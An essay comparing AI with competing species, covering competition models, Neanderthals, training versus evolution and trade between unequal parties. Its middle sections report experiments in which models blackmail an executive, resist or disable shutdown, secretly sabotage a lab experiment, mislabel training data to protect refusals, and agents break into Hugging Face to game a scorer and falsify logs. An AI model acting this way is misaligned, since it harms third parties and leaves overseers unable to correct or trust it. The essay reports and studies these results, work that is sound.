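Competitive exclusion is the principle that two populations living on exactly the same limited resource cannot coexist indefinitely. The biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated it in the 1930s with single-celled organisms of the genus *Paramecium*. When he grew two species on the same food in a tube, one died out, but that same species coexisted with a third that fed mainly in a different part of the tube. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* applies the principle to the Neanderthals and suggests that modern humans could have kept them out of the best places to live merely by being present.

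Two equations, named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, describe this kind of competition:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁[1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂[1 − (N₂ + aN₁)/K₂]

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which they would grow with plentiful resources. K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, the number of each that the region could support without the other. The overlap, a, measures how much the two populations need the same resources. It is 0 if they share none, and 1 if an extra member of the other population uses up as much of what a population needs as an extra member of its own.

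Suppose the overlap is complete and the carrying capacities are 105 and 100. The second population stops growing when the total reaches 100, but the first can keep growing until the total is 105. Between those totals, the first population's growth makes the second shrink. Eventually there are 105 of the first and none of the second, although the first was only 5% better at living off the region and never attacked the second.

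With an overlap of 0.8, both populations can survive, because each uses some resources that the other does not. The second population's capacity is 100 in every row of this table.

| Capacity of the first population | Final size of the first | Final size of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 69 | 44 |
| 115 | 97 | 22 |
| 120 | 111 | 11 |
| 125 | 125 | 0 |

The second population survives only while its own capacity exceeds the overlap multiplied by the first population's capacity. If its capacity is 100, it disappears once the first population's capacity reaches 125 with an overlap of 0.8, or 1,000 with an overlap of 0.1. Separate resources are therefore good protection against a rival with a fixed capacity, but they may not be enough against one that keeps finding ways to support more of its own kind.

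A more detailed simulation suggests that modern humans had a large advantage. In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, Timmermann (2020) simulated two populations that ate the same food, sometimes interbred, and moved across a landscape with changing temperatures and vegetation. He could switch climate change, interbreeding and competition on or off and compare the results with the archaeological and genetic record. Abrupt climate shifts mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but they did not cause the general extinction. The simulation reproduced the extinction realistically only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better than Neanderthals at using scarce food.

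The source of this advantage is not part of the model. The IBS Center for Climate Physics, which Timmermann directs, lists better hunting, resistance to disease and higher fertility as possible sources. Only the first has much to do with intelligence. Timmermann also points out that Neanderthals had survived more dramatic climate shifts than those at the time they vanished.

Timmermann's result seems to conflict with the equations, in which a 5% advantage is enough. Part of the explanation is probably that a small advantage works slowly. The baseline model of Vaesen and colleagues has a growth rate of about 0.8% a year. At that rate, with complete overlap and a region that modern humans have already filled, a 5% advantage would shrink the Neanderthal population by 0.04% a year, halving it about every 1,700 years. After 6,000 years, about 9% of the Neanderthals would be left. With a 20% advantage,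 about one in 15,000 would be left. A small advantage can therefore decide which group wins, but explaining a quick victory requires a large advantage or some other pressure.

### Whether people and AI need the same things

Applying these equations to AI requires estimating how much the resources used by people and machines overlap. Both use electricity, water and land, although data centres take up far less land than farms. They do not compete directly for food or oxygen. The overlap in income may be greater. Most people live on wages, and an AI system that does the same work for less money competes with them for those wages, even though it does not need a salary.

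*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, finds some hope in the differences. When animals and plants evolved, they found new ways to live, while bacteria continued in their old ones. Machines might similarly mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people. The table suggests a limit to this hope, since a rival that grows enough can displace a population even when they share few resources. But the equations treat the overlap in resources as fixed, and laws could lower it by reserving farmland or electricity for people.

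The same article describes a more indirect kind of competition, between two countries run by AI in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One country devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure, and the other spends less on people and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger, may conquer the first, and may eventually decide to do without its own citizens. People could lose out even if many AI systems tried to look after them. The article recommends that people try to remain economically useful.

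The force of this example depends on what share of its resources a country would use to look after people. If it used a tenth, a rival that used none might soon pull ahead. If it used a millionth, the difference would probably be too small to determine which country wins, since geography, alliances and luck also matter. Countries have coexisted for centuries despite much larger differences in efficiency.

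Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers at Google and universities in Montreal, rejected the comparison with competing species in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*. They argued that superior intelligence does not decide which species survives. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that wiped out about three quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

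According to the essay, one species can cause another's extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or consuming it, or changing the environment it needs. Richards and colleagues argued that none of these applied to AI at the time. AI systems did not compete with people for resources, because people supplied their chips, electricity and raw materials. They could not physically hunt anyone. Their effect on the climate was small, and people decided how many data centres to build.

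They concluded that a superintelligence would recognise its dependence on people and try to preserve humanity. It might see people as unnecessary if mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation all ran without human workers, but they did not expect such an economy in the foreseeable future because they thought robots were improving much more slowly than software. They also thought that each major step towards full automation, and any plan to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction, would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger and intervene.

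A published reply to the essay accepts that intelligence has rarely decided extinctions over the history of life. It argues that differences in intelligence were usually too small to outweigh other advantages, and that humans are the exception. People nearly wiped out rhinos without malice towards them, partly because some believed the horns had medicinal value. The reply also grants that AI depends on people, but only for now. Countries that want an economic or military lead have a reason to hand more of their infrastructure to AI, whether this takes 15 years or 150. An AI that planned to act against people could hide its intentions until it no longer needed them.

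The essay is more convincing about the present than about the future. An AI system that cannot repair a power station has a strong reason to keep alive the people who can. But each checkpoint protects people only if someone is willing to stop there, and automating a mine or a port will look like ordinary business to the company that does it. The reply gives no evidence that an AI would want to be rid of people, and the history of rhinos falls well short of supporting its confident claim that a superintelligence could deceive everyone for years.

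The essay also treats competition too narrowly. People supply AI systems with electricity, but sometimes other people go without it as a result. If a data centre outbids a town's factories for power, residents lose jobs even though humans own the data centre and the AI inside wants nothing. Such competition can begin long before any AI system could survive on its own.

### AI as an invasive species

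An invasive species is one that people move to a new region, where it spreads and does harm. The comparison suits AI in one respect, because people often introduce such species on purpose. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across much of northern Australia and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them because they had no experience of toads.

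Grey squirrels have displaced red squirrels from most of England and Wales through competition, and nobody attributes this to greater intelligence. British landowners imported the greys from North America in the nineteenth century to decorate their estates. The two species compete for food, and the greys carry a virus that rarely harms greys but usually kills reds.

In New Zealand, by contrast, roughly 2,000 native plant species now share the wild with about as many introduced ones, yet only a few of the natives have died out. Most species introduced to a new place fail to establish themselves. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that a newcomer usually eliminates the residents. It does show that a newcomer can be hard to remove once it has spread, even when people badly want to remove it, which is a reason for caution before a release whether or not the newcomer is intelligent.

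### What carries over to AI

Nobody knows whether modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals, so the Neanderthals' disappearance does not establish that the more intelligent population wins. Kolodny and Feldman found no unequivocal evidence in skulls or genes of a difference in intelligence, and the two populations left indistinguishable tools in the Levant for a long period before the replacement. Currie and Meneganzin report that Neanderthals made ornaments before modern humans reached Europe. This uncertainty makes the Neanderthals a weaker example of what superior intelligence can do, but it should not reassure someone who expects AI to remain roughly as capable as people, because modern humans may have replaced the Neanderthals without being more intelligent.

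Humanity also doesn't face the problems of very small populations, since there are over 100,000 times as many people as the highest estimate of the Neanderthal population. Any argument that AI could cause human extinction has to rest on a much stronger cause than the ones in these models.

Interbreeding, which let Neanderthal genes survive in the newcomers' descendants, also has no close equivalent between people and AI. The writer in the forum exchange suggested that humanity's best long-run hope might be to merge with AI. The Neanderthals are a discouraging precedent for merging, since they survive only as about 2% of the DNA of most people outside Africa.

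AI could also displace people without hostility. Suppose that people and AI systems were equally good at a job, and that employers chose between them at random whenever a post became vacant. If some posts given to AI never went back to people, perhaps because nobody trained people for them any more, people would eventually hold none of the jobs, even if the AI systems did not seek the work. Kolodny and Feldman's model has the same structure, in that only one side's losses are permanent.

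People could interrupt that process because they can see it happening. A Neanderthal band could not have known how many others were left across Europe, or that their numbers had been falling for a thousand years. Governments today count jobs every month, and they could pay to keep training people or reserve some decisions for humans while some were still qualified to make them.

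## How AI differs because people build and train it

Neanderthals and gorillas could not influence what modern humans were like, but people have far more say over AI. Companies choose what an AI system learns from, test it before release, and can keep it off the market if they dislike the results. This difference is the most common objection to the species comparison, and it concerns goals, where the comparison is weakest.

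Carlsmith accepts that people design AI but doubts that this gives them enough control over it. When he has to be brief, he describes the danger as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", which makes the weaker species the inventor. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, he says people are pouring resources into learning how to build something like a second advanced species. He adds that they do not yet understand it, and that it is not clear they will be able to control it.

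The way developers make these systems gives his doubt some support. A language model such as Claude or GPT is a network with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers first have the network predict the next word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm changes the values slightly to improve similar predictions. Developers then train the network on examples of a helpful assistant, let it attempt tasks, score the results, and adjust the values again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

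Developers choose the training text, the examples and the scoring, but nobody directly writes the goals that end up in the network. Two networks could earn the same scores for different reasons. For example, one might be honest in general and the other only where dishonesty would have lowered its score.

### Whether machines would want to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that stories of AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have both because natural selection is a competition, so people assume the two belong together. People could design a machine that is excellent at solving problems but has no interest in ruling anyone.

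Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the drive for dominance evolved in certain social animals and is not a product of intelligence. LeCun's favourite example is the orangutan, which is about as clever as a chimpanzee but lives mostly alone and shows little interest in dominating others. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, likewise thinks that people who fear AI draw a false analogy between human nature and computers, which need not have our evolved emotions.

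These writers are right that intelligence and ambition are separable, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on the same distinction. But a machine that doesn't value ruling for its own sake might still want power as a means to other goals. In Patel's interview *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith replies with this instrumental convergence argument, saying that power is, almost by definition, useful for many different values.

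LeCun answered Russell on this point in a 2019 online debate, saying that engineers would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Their disagreement is mostly about engineering. Adding a safeguard is easy if someone writes the objective by hand, but much harder if the objective emerges from training and nobody can identify it by inspecting the network.

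In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel compared training to bringing up children. Parents punish children for saying things that clash with their culture's values, and the children grow to resemble their parents. He also said that present models do not really seem to scheme against people. The comparison is encouraging, but parents have much less to teach because children start out with human brains and feelings. Developers cannot assume that an AI system starts with either.

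AI systems can also show motives that evolved in humans, even though the systems themselves did not evolve. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of ambition, revenge and the fear of death, and a model that can continue such writing can also imitate characters who have those motives. If the model controls an email account while it does this, the imitation can cause real harm. Competition between AI systems after their release could also favour self-preserving ones.

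### Evolution as a training process

Many people who expect training to produce unwanted goals compare it to evolution, with natural selection as the developer and humans as the AI system. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but humans evolved to want sex, food, status and the company of their children rather than copies of their genes. In the past, these desires usually led to surviving descendants. Contraception lets people have sex without reproducing, and more than half of the world's countries now have birth rates too low to keep their populations steady without immigration.

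An AI company could likewise reward a system for being helpful and end up with one that pursues something else, such as approval or high scores, that went along with helpfulness during training. The difference might not show until the system had new options, as humans did once they had contraception.

Some writers also draw a conclusion about speed from evolution. As Pope (2023) describes their argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, evolution produced human minds, which then improved human abilities far faster than evolution had. AI training might similarly produce something inside the system that improves much faster than training can improve it. The "sharp left turn" is the sudden jump in ability that would follow, and these writers fear that safety measures that worked on the weaker system would then fail.

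Pope replies that the human jump had a special cause. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. Human culture removed this bottleneck by letting people pass on what they learned. AI training never had it, because the training algorithm stores what the network learns directly in the network. AI systems therefore have no store of wasted learning to start using all at once.

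One reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, objects that this account misleads readers about evolutionary history. Animals pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees in parts of West Africa, for example, learn to crack nuts with stones by watching their mothers, yet chimpanzees had no explosion of ability. If nobody knows exactly what set off the human rise, an equivalent in AI can't be ruled out. Today's models also have a version of the bottleneck, since most of what a copy works out during a task is lost when the task ends.

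Pope objects that the contraception example compares two separate training runs. The worry about AI is that a single trained network's goals will generalise badly when it moves from training to a new setting. But modern people were born in the modern world and learned most of their tastes there, rather than training on the savannah and then moving to a city. Ancestral and modern humans are more like two networks of the same design that learned from different data, so it is no surprise that they behave differently.

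This is a good objection to the simplest version of the example, but it does not refute the example altogether. Most of the American women who began taking the contraceptive pill in the early 1960s had grown up without it. They were adults with settled desires and a new option, so their case is much closer to that of one trained network in a new setting. People also still inherit a liking for sweetness and, later in life, for sex, so not everything starts again with each generation.

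Pope also concluded that people should not use evolution at all to forecast AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this quite a leap. It argues that evolution could still be relevant even if we could fully explain one episode in human history, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases.

Contraception shows that a process can select for a result without producing creatures that want it. It doesn't show how often this happens, and developers have advantages over evolution. Natural selection could not prepare humans for contraception in advance, whereas developers can add a new situation to the training data if they think of it first.

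### Dogs and foxes

Selective breeding resembles AI training more than natural selection does, because someone decides which traits to favour. People turned wolves into dogs over at least 15,000 years, and an experiment in Siberia suggests such changes can happen much faster.

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. His staff tested how each young fox reacted to people and let only a small minority, the tamest, breed. Foxes in the tamest class whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev's death, reported in 1999 that this class made up 18% of pups after ten generations, 35% after twenty, and 70 to 80% by the time she wrote.

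A standard formula in genetics describes the speed of such changes:

R = h²S.

S is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their generation, h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes, and R is how far the next generation rises. Trut estimated h² for the foxes' reactions to people at about 0.35. If breeders choose parents that score 2 points above average on a scale of tameness, the pups will score about 0.7 points above it. Ten generations at that rate would raise the average by about 7 points.

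The foxes had a head start because people had already bred their ancestors on fur farms for decades. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that one species can deliberately make another friendlier, which is why the researcher Matthew Barnett has compared AI systems to golden retrievers. Belyaev's institute also bred a line of foxes for aggression, and those foxes attacked the bars of their cages when people came near. The method worked equally well in both directions, so the result depended on which trait the breeders selected.

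Belyaev's foxes could not know that their behaviour in front of a stranger would decide whether they had pups, so they had no reason to pretend to be tame. An AI system that understands its own training, however, might behave well because it recognises a test. Belyaev's staff could also correct their mistakes in the next generation because a badly bred fox could not stop them, while an advanced AI system might be able to resist correction.

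### Blackmail in controlled tests

Researchers have begun to directly test what trained systems do when their goals conflict with those of the people in charge. *Agentic misalignment*, published by Anthropic in 2025, tested 16 models from several developers, each managing email at a fictional firm. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it with another system and that he was having an affair. The researchers made blackmail appear to be the only way to prevent the replacement.

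They varied the set-up to separate two motives. In one version, the model was told to serve American interests, the firm was abandoning that goal, and the model was about to be replaced. In another, the replacement had the same aims as the firm and the model. In a third, the model was not going to be replaced, but it could leak secret plans to a rival firm that shared its goal. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of 100 runs in which the model took the harmful action.

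| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goal | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking secrets: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. GPT-4.1 clearly used harm as a means, since it stopped blackmailing once it had no goal to protect. Claude Opus 4 hardly changed, which could suggest that it valued its own survival. But Anthropic also found that in some runs models distrusted the description of the replacement or assumed that a shutdown would be bad for the firm, and it could not tell these explanations apart.

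When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. In a separate version, they asked it to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was in a test. This comparison is suggestive at best, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

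The researchers repeatedly revised the scenario to make two of the Claude models misbehave, and they gave every model only two options, failing at its goal or causing harm. Real employees and AI agents usually have other options. Anthropic knew of no such misbehavior in actual use when it published the results. The rates therefore show that ordinary training had not ruled out blackmail, but not how often it would happen in a real office.

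A later study by the same company, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), looked for the cause. It concluded that the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with very few cases in which the model used email or other tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model relied on what it had learned from general text and treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

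This explanation supports both sides of the argument about evolved drives. Pinker and LeCun can point out that the model did not blackmail anyone out of a lust for power. But it had apparently learned to act like the fictional AIs in human writing, and in a real case the blackmail would harm the executive whatever its cause.

### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind then ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting the model as compliant only if it allowed the shutdown straight away. With no advance warning, it complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers told it beforehand to accept a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When they made clear that this instruction took priority over every other one, compliance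 reached 100%, even when they added that a newer model would replace Gemini.

The same wording also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The DeepMind researchers concluded that the models had resisted mostly because it was unclear which instruction mattered more, and that the test was poor evidence of a wish to survive. Palisade had itself tried clearer wording, which reduced the resistance but didn't end it, so the result depends heavily on the exact wording.

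A critic of this conclusion replied that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this behaviour. The model needs no lasting wish to survive, because each new task gives it a reason to avoid a shutdown. A defender answered that the behaviour would be much less dangerous if developers could reliably override it with a rule in plain language. The critic doubted that they could write such a rule for every harmful shortcut a capable system might find. The experiment supports the defender, but only for one rule in one simple setting.

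Later results are mixed. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that the risk of self-preserving sabotage fell almost to zero when the prompt did not stress the importance of a goal. The team also said that companies almost never use such language in practice. But researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown of another AI system in 99.7% of trials when the two had worked well together before. This behavior would be odd if the model were pursuing only its assigned task.

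*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of whether people can halt AI agents, notes that these dilemmas are stylised, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody has measured how often the behaviour occurs in real use. It cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which resistance to shutdown was among the rarest motives for misconduct, at about 16%. Researchers are trying to make the tests more lifelike. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of an agent's ordinary work into shutdown tests and lets the agent check whether the request is genuine. One reason agents give for carrying on is that they put the task first.

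*The Law of Stop* also distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. A model can only produce text, and its resistance has no effect unless a program carries out the commands in that text. People can therefore keep control of a badly behaved model by limiting what the program may do. People have this advantage because they built the system, but it shrinks as companies give agents more permissions to make them more useful.

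### AI systems that take part in training

The objection from design assumes that people design AI systems. AI systems now do part of this work, including running experiments and grading the examples that other systems learn from. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a system disagrees with the people it works for.

In one scenario, a model worked as a research agent in a fictional AI laboratory. The team wanted to remove part of another model's ability to report on itself, and the agent had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered but told the team in another eight. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once. Ten other models never did in 200 runs, although most of them intervened openly in at least some runs.

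The researchers searched for scenarios that would make particular models misbehave, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results are not a fair comparison of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Still, a laboratory that relied on such an agent could wrongly believe it had changed a model.

In a second experiment, which bears even more directly on who shapes AI, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to judge whether another model had obeyed its instructions. The other model had refused, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The judges also learned that developers would use transcripts with this label to train models to stop refusing in this way. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that developers would use transcripts with the other label instead,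 it was wrong in only 3.3%.

Under a stricter definition of compliance, the error rates of all the Claude judges fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%, partly because some of them declined to give a label. Developers who receive false labels lose some control over what the next model learns, even if the judge had good motives. Many people would sympathise with the judges, since some of the refusals they protected concerned mass surveillance.

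### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why about 700 of them joined in. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

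The agents' attack on Hugging Face began with tasks that were impossible by mistake. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They believed the scorer would check whether they had used the intended method, although OpenAI had set up no such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% quickly took part.

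In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, all on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not the people at OpenAI.

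The agents were trying to get a passing score, and this narrow aim led them to break into a company that had nothing to do with their assignment. Nothing in these findings suggests a wish to rule anyone. The break-in is the closest real example of Carlsmith's reply to Pinker and LeCun. But the agents sought access to computers for one purpose over a few days, which is very far from seeking lasting power over people.

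OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also had to use AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read most of the transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report posted on a forum, describes one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to participate. A reader there criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

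Claude models also caused real security incidents in 2026 during tests of their hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, each incident involved a single copy of Claude that didn't work with other agents or try to hide what it had done, and in some cases it tried to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, but Anthropic is assessing its own product.

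People can also decide not to release an AI system that behaves badly in testing, such as a model that ignores the limits of its permissions. Gorillas never had this option with humans. But holding back a release would not remove the risk inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began.

### Training that reduced misconduct

Anthropic's later work on blackmail is the best evidence that developers can correct such faults. Kutasov and colleagues started with a version of Claude that misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system turned down a similar opportunity to misbehave reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

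A quite different kind of example, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model was never in the dilemma itself, so it could not have improved by memorising the right answer to the test. Claude wrote and revised much of this material, so the study is a modest example of AI systems helping to correct AI systems. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misconduct was 19 times higher.

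No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. A perfect score means less if developers trained the model on similar scenarios, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can make misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Training on their advice examples is more promising because it also improved behavior on a broader set of tests.

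Developers also publish overall judgements of risk. In 2025 Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage as very low but not fully negligible, and METR agreed after reviewing the report. Anthropic gave this rating mainly because it was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and thought the model couldn't carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. The same model had blackmailed the fictional executive in 96% of runs, but a model can behave terribly in a contrived scene and still pose little danger in practice.

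Anthropic's second reason would not apply to a superintelligence, which by definition would be much better than people at planning and deception. Its developers would have to rely almost entirely on evidence about its goals, and so far all such evidence comes from systems that people could still stop. The blackmail tests and the Hugging Face attack cannot prove that a superintelligence would turn against people, because better training may have removed those faults by the time anyone builds one. The improved scores cannot prove that it would be safe either. Friendly behavior is enough to show that a fox is friendly, but a system that understands its position could have a reason to behave well only until it no longer needed to.

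## Dependence, trade and coexistence between unequal parties

An AI system that does not share people's goals might still leave them alone if it gained more by trading with them than by getting rid of them. Gorillas and ants never had this protection, because they could not bargain with humans. People and AI systems can talk to each other, and people already pay for the work AI systems do. Some writers therefore think the animal comparisons leave out trade, which could be the most important relationship between humans and AI.

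### Trade with ants

When someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with people, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. The reasoning is that ants have nothing people want, and that people could take anything they did want. In the essay *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), a co-founder of AI Impacts, says why she thinks this is mostly wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, look for leaks inside walls, carry glue into cracks and keep other insects off crops. People couldn't take these services by force, since killing a colony would yield only its dirt and the crumbs it was eating.

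Grace also estimated a wage for ants. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and she guessed that $5 a day might tempt them away from foraging. She thought a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for that amount, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Her figures are guesses that depend on other guesses, but ants would be a cheap way to clean a pipe even if they cost several times as much.

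In her view, people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. People can't tell ants what they want or what they would offer in return, and an ant may lack the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. If ants understood that leaving a kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, people would not need to poison them. AI systems and people can already discuss far more complicated deals than this.

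Even a little communication can greatly improve cooperation between species. In parts of Africa, the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests. The people smoke out the bees and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016) tested the call that honey hunters in northern Mozambique use to attract the birds, and found that it raised the hunters' chance of being guided from about a third to two thirds. This relationship is a mutualism, meaning that both populations benefit. It depends on people wanting wild honey, and fewer people follow the birds where they keep bees or buy sugar instead.

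Grace concedes that humans may one day have less to offer AI than talking ants would have to offer us. Ants can do things at their own scale that people cannot, but AI may eventually do everything at least as well as people. People could still offer to stay out of AI's way, as talking ants could offer to stay out of our kitchens. In return, an AI would give people no more than the resources it would need to remove them.

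### Comparative advantage

People could have something to sell even if AI were better at everything. A party has a comparative advantage in producing something if it gives up less of other goods to do so than its trading partner would, and this can be true even if it is worse at producing every good. David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why countries trade.

Suppose an AI and a human can each make two goods, A and B.

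| | A in an hour | B in an hour | A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI makes B 25 times as fast as the human, but it gives up two units of A for every unit of B it makes. If the goods trade one for one, the human can spend an hour making 2 units of B and trade them for 2 units of A, twice as much A as the human could have made in that hour. The AI gets those 2 units of B for 2 units of A, instead of giving up 4 units of A to make them. Both gain at any exchange rate between half a unit and two units of A per unit of B.

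The principle implies that some trade is worthwhile, but it does not guarantee that the human can earn a living. The AI would pay at most 4 units of A for an hour of human work, and it can make those units itself in 144 seconds. The human also needs land, water and energy. If the resources that support an hour of human work could instead run a second copy of the AI for more than 144 seconds, the copy would produce more than the human's work is worth. An owner who cared only about output would then gain by replacing the human.

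In his 2024 essay on sunlight, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist. Ricardo could assume this when he wrote about England and Portugal, because neither country was about to clear out the other and use its land. Yudkowsky adds that the principle did not guarantee that Europeans would get richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, since the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the Native Americans' labour.

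The conflict over land seems physically possible, based on rough figures. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. A solar farm that size, at an average of 10 watts per square metre, would produce about 20 kilowatts, enough to run a dozen or so current AI chips. But AI companies would cover many deserts and roofs with solar panels before they needed cropland. And if people owned the land and others respected their ownership, they could rent it out and live better than they had by working. Replacement is a danger mainly to people who own nothing, or whose property a stronger party can ignore.

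Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the value of human work also depends on which resource the AI is short of. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If computer chips limit its progress, it might pay people to maintain its servers and keep its chips working on primes, since people do not need chips to live. If energy is the limit, it would do better to do the maintenance itself, because people use more energy than it does for the same work. Salib and Goldstein say that this energy-limited AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

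The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates how large the difference in energy use could be. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades the AI one video for two hamburgers, the AI saves 10 joules. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used.

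Salib and Goldstein expect that more capable AI could ease an energy shortage, for example by inventing working fusion reactors. But factories could also make chips so cheaply that electricity became the scarce resource again. People's bargaining position might therefore change several times even if their own abilities stayed the same.

### Horses after the engine

Yudkowsky's other example is the horse, whose labour lost its value when engines improved. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after steam engines had arrived. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but also created work for them carrying goods to and from the stations. Later engines were small enough to power carts, buses and ploughs, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses were working.

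Clark points out that there was always a wage at which all of these horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. The horses still had a comparative advantage. Around 1915, about a quarter of US cropland grew feed for horses and mules, so a farmer who bought a tractor could use some of that land for crops to sell.

Someone counting horses in 1890 could have concluded that half a century of railways had been good for them. Steady human employment during the first decades of AI would likewise be weak evidence of what happens once machines can do the remaining tasks. A reader of the post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* accepted that comparative advantage protects people from AI that works as a tool, but not from AI that does whole jobs much more cheaply than any human could.

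People have several advantages that horses lacked. Horses could not save money, vote or learn another trade, and their owners decided whether they bred. They also could not hire one another, whereas people might go on paying each other for haircuts if AI systems had more valuable things to do, as Salib and Goldstein suggest. The main difference, though, is that people currently own the machines, so they could earn income from the machines that replace them, which horses could not do when tractors replaced them.

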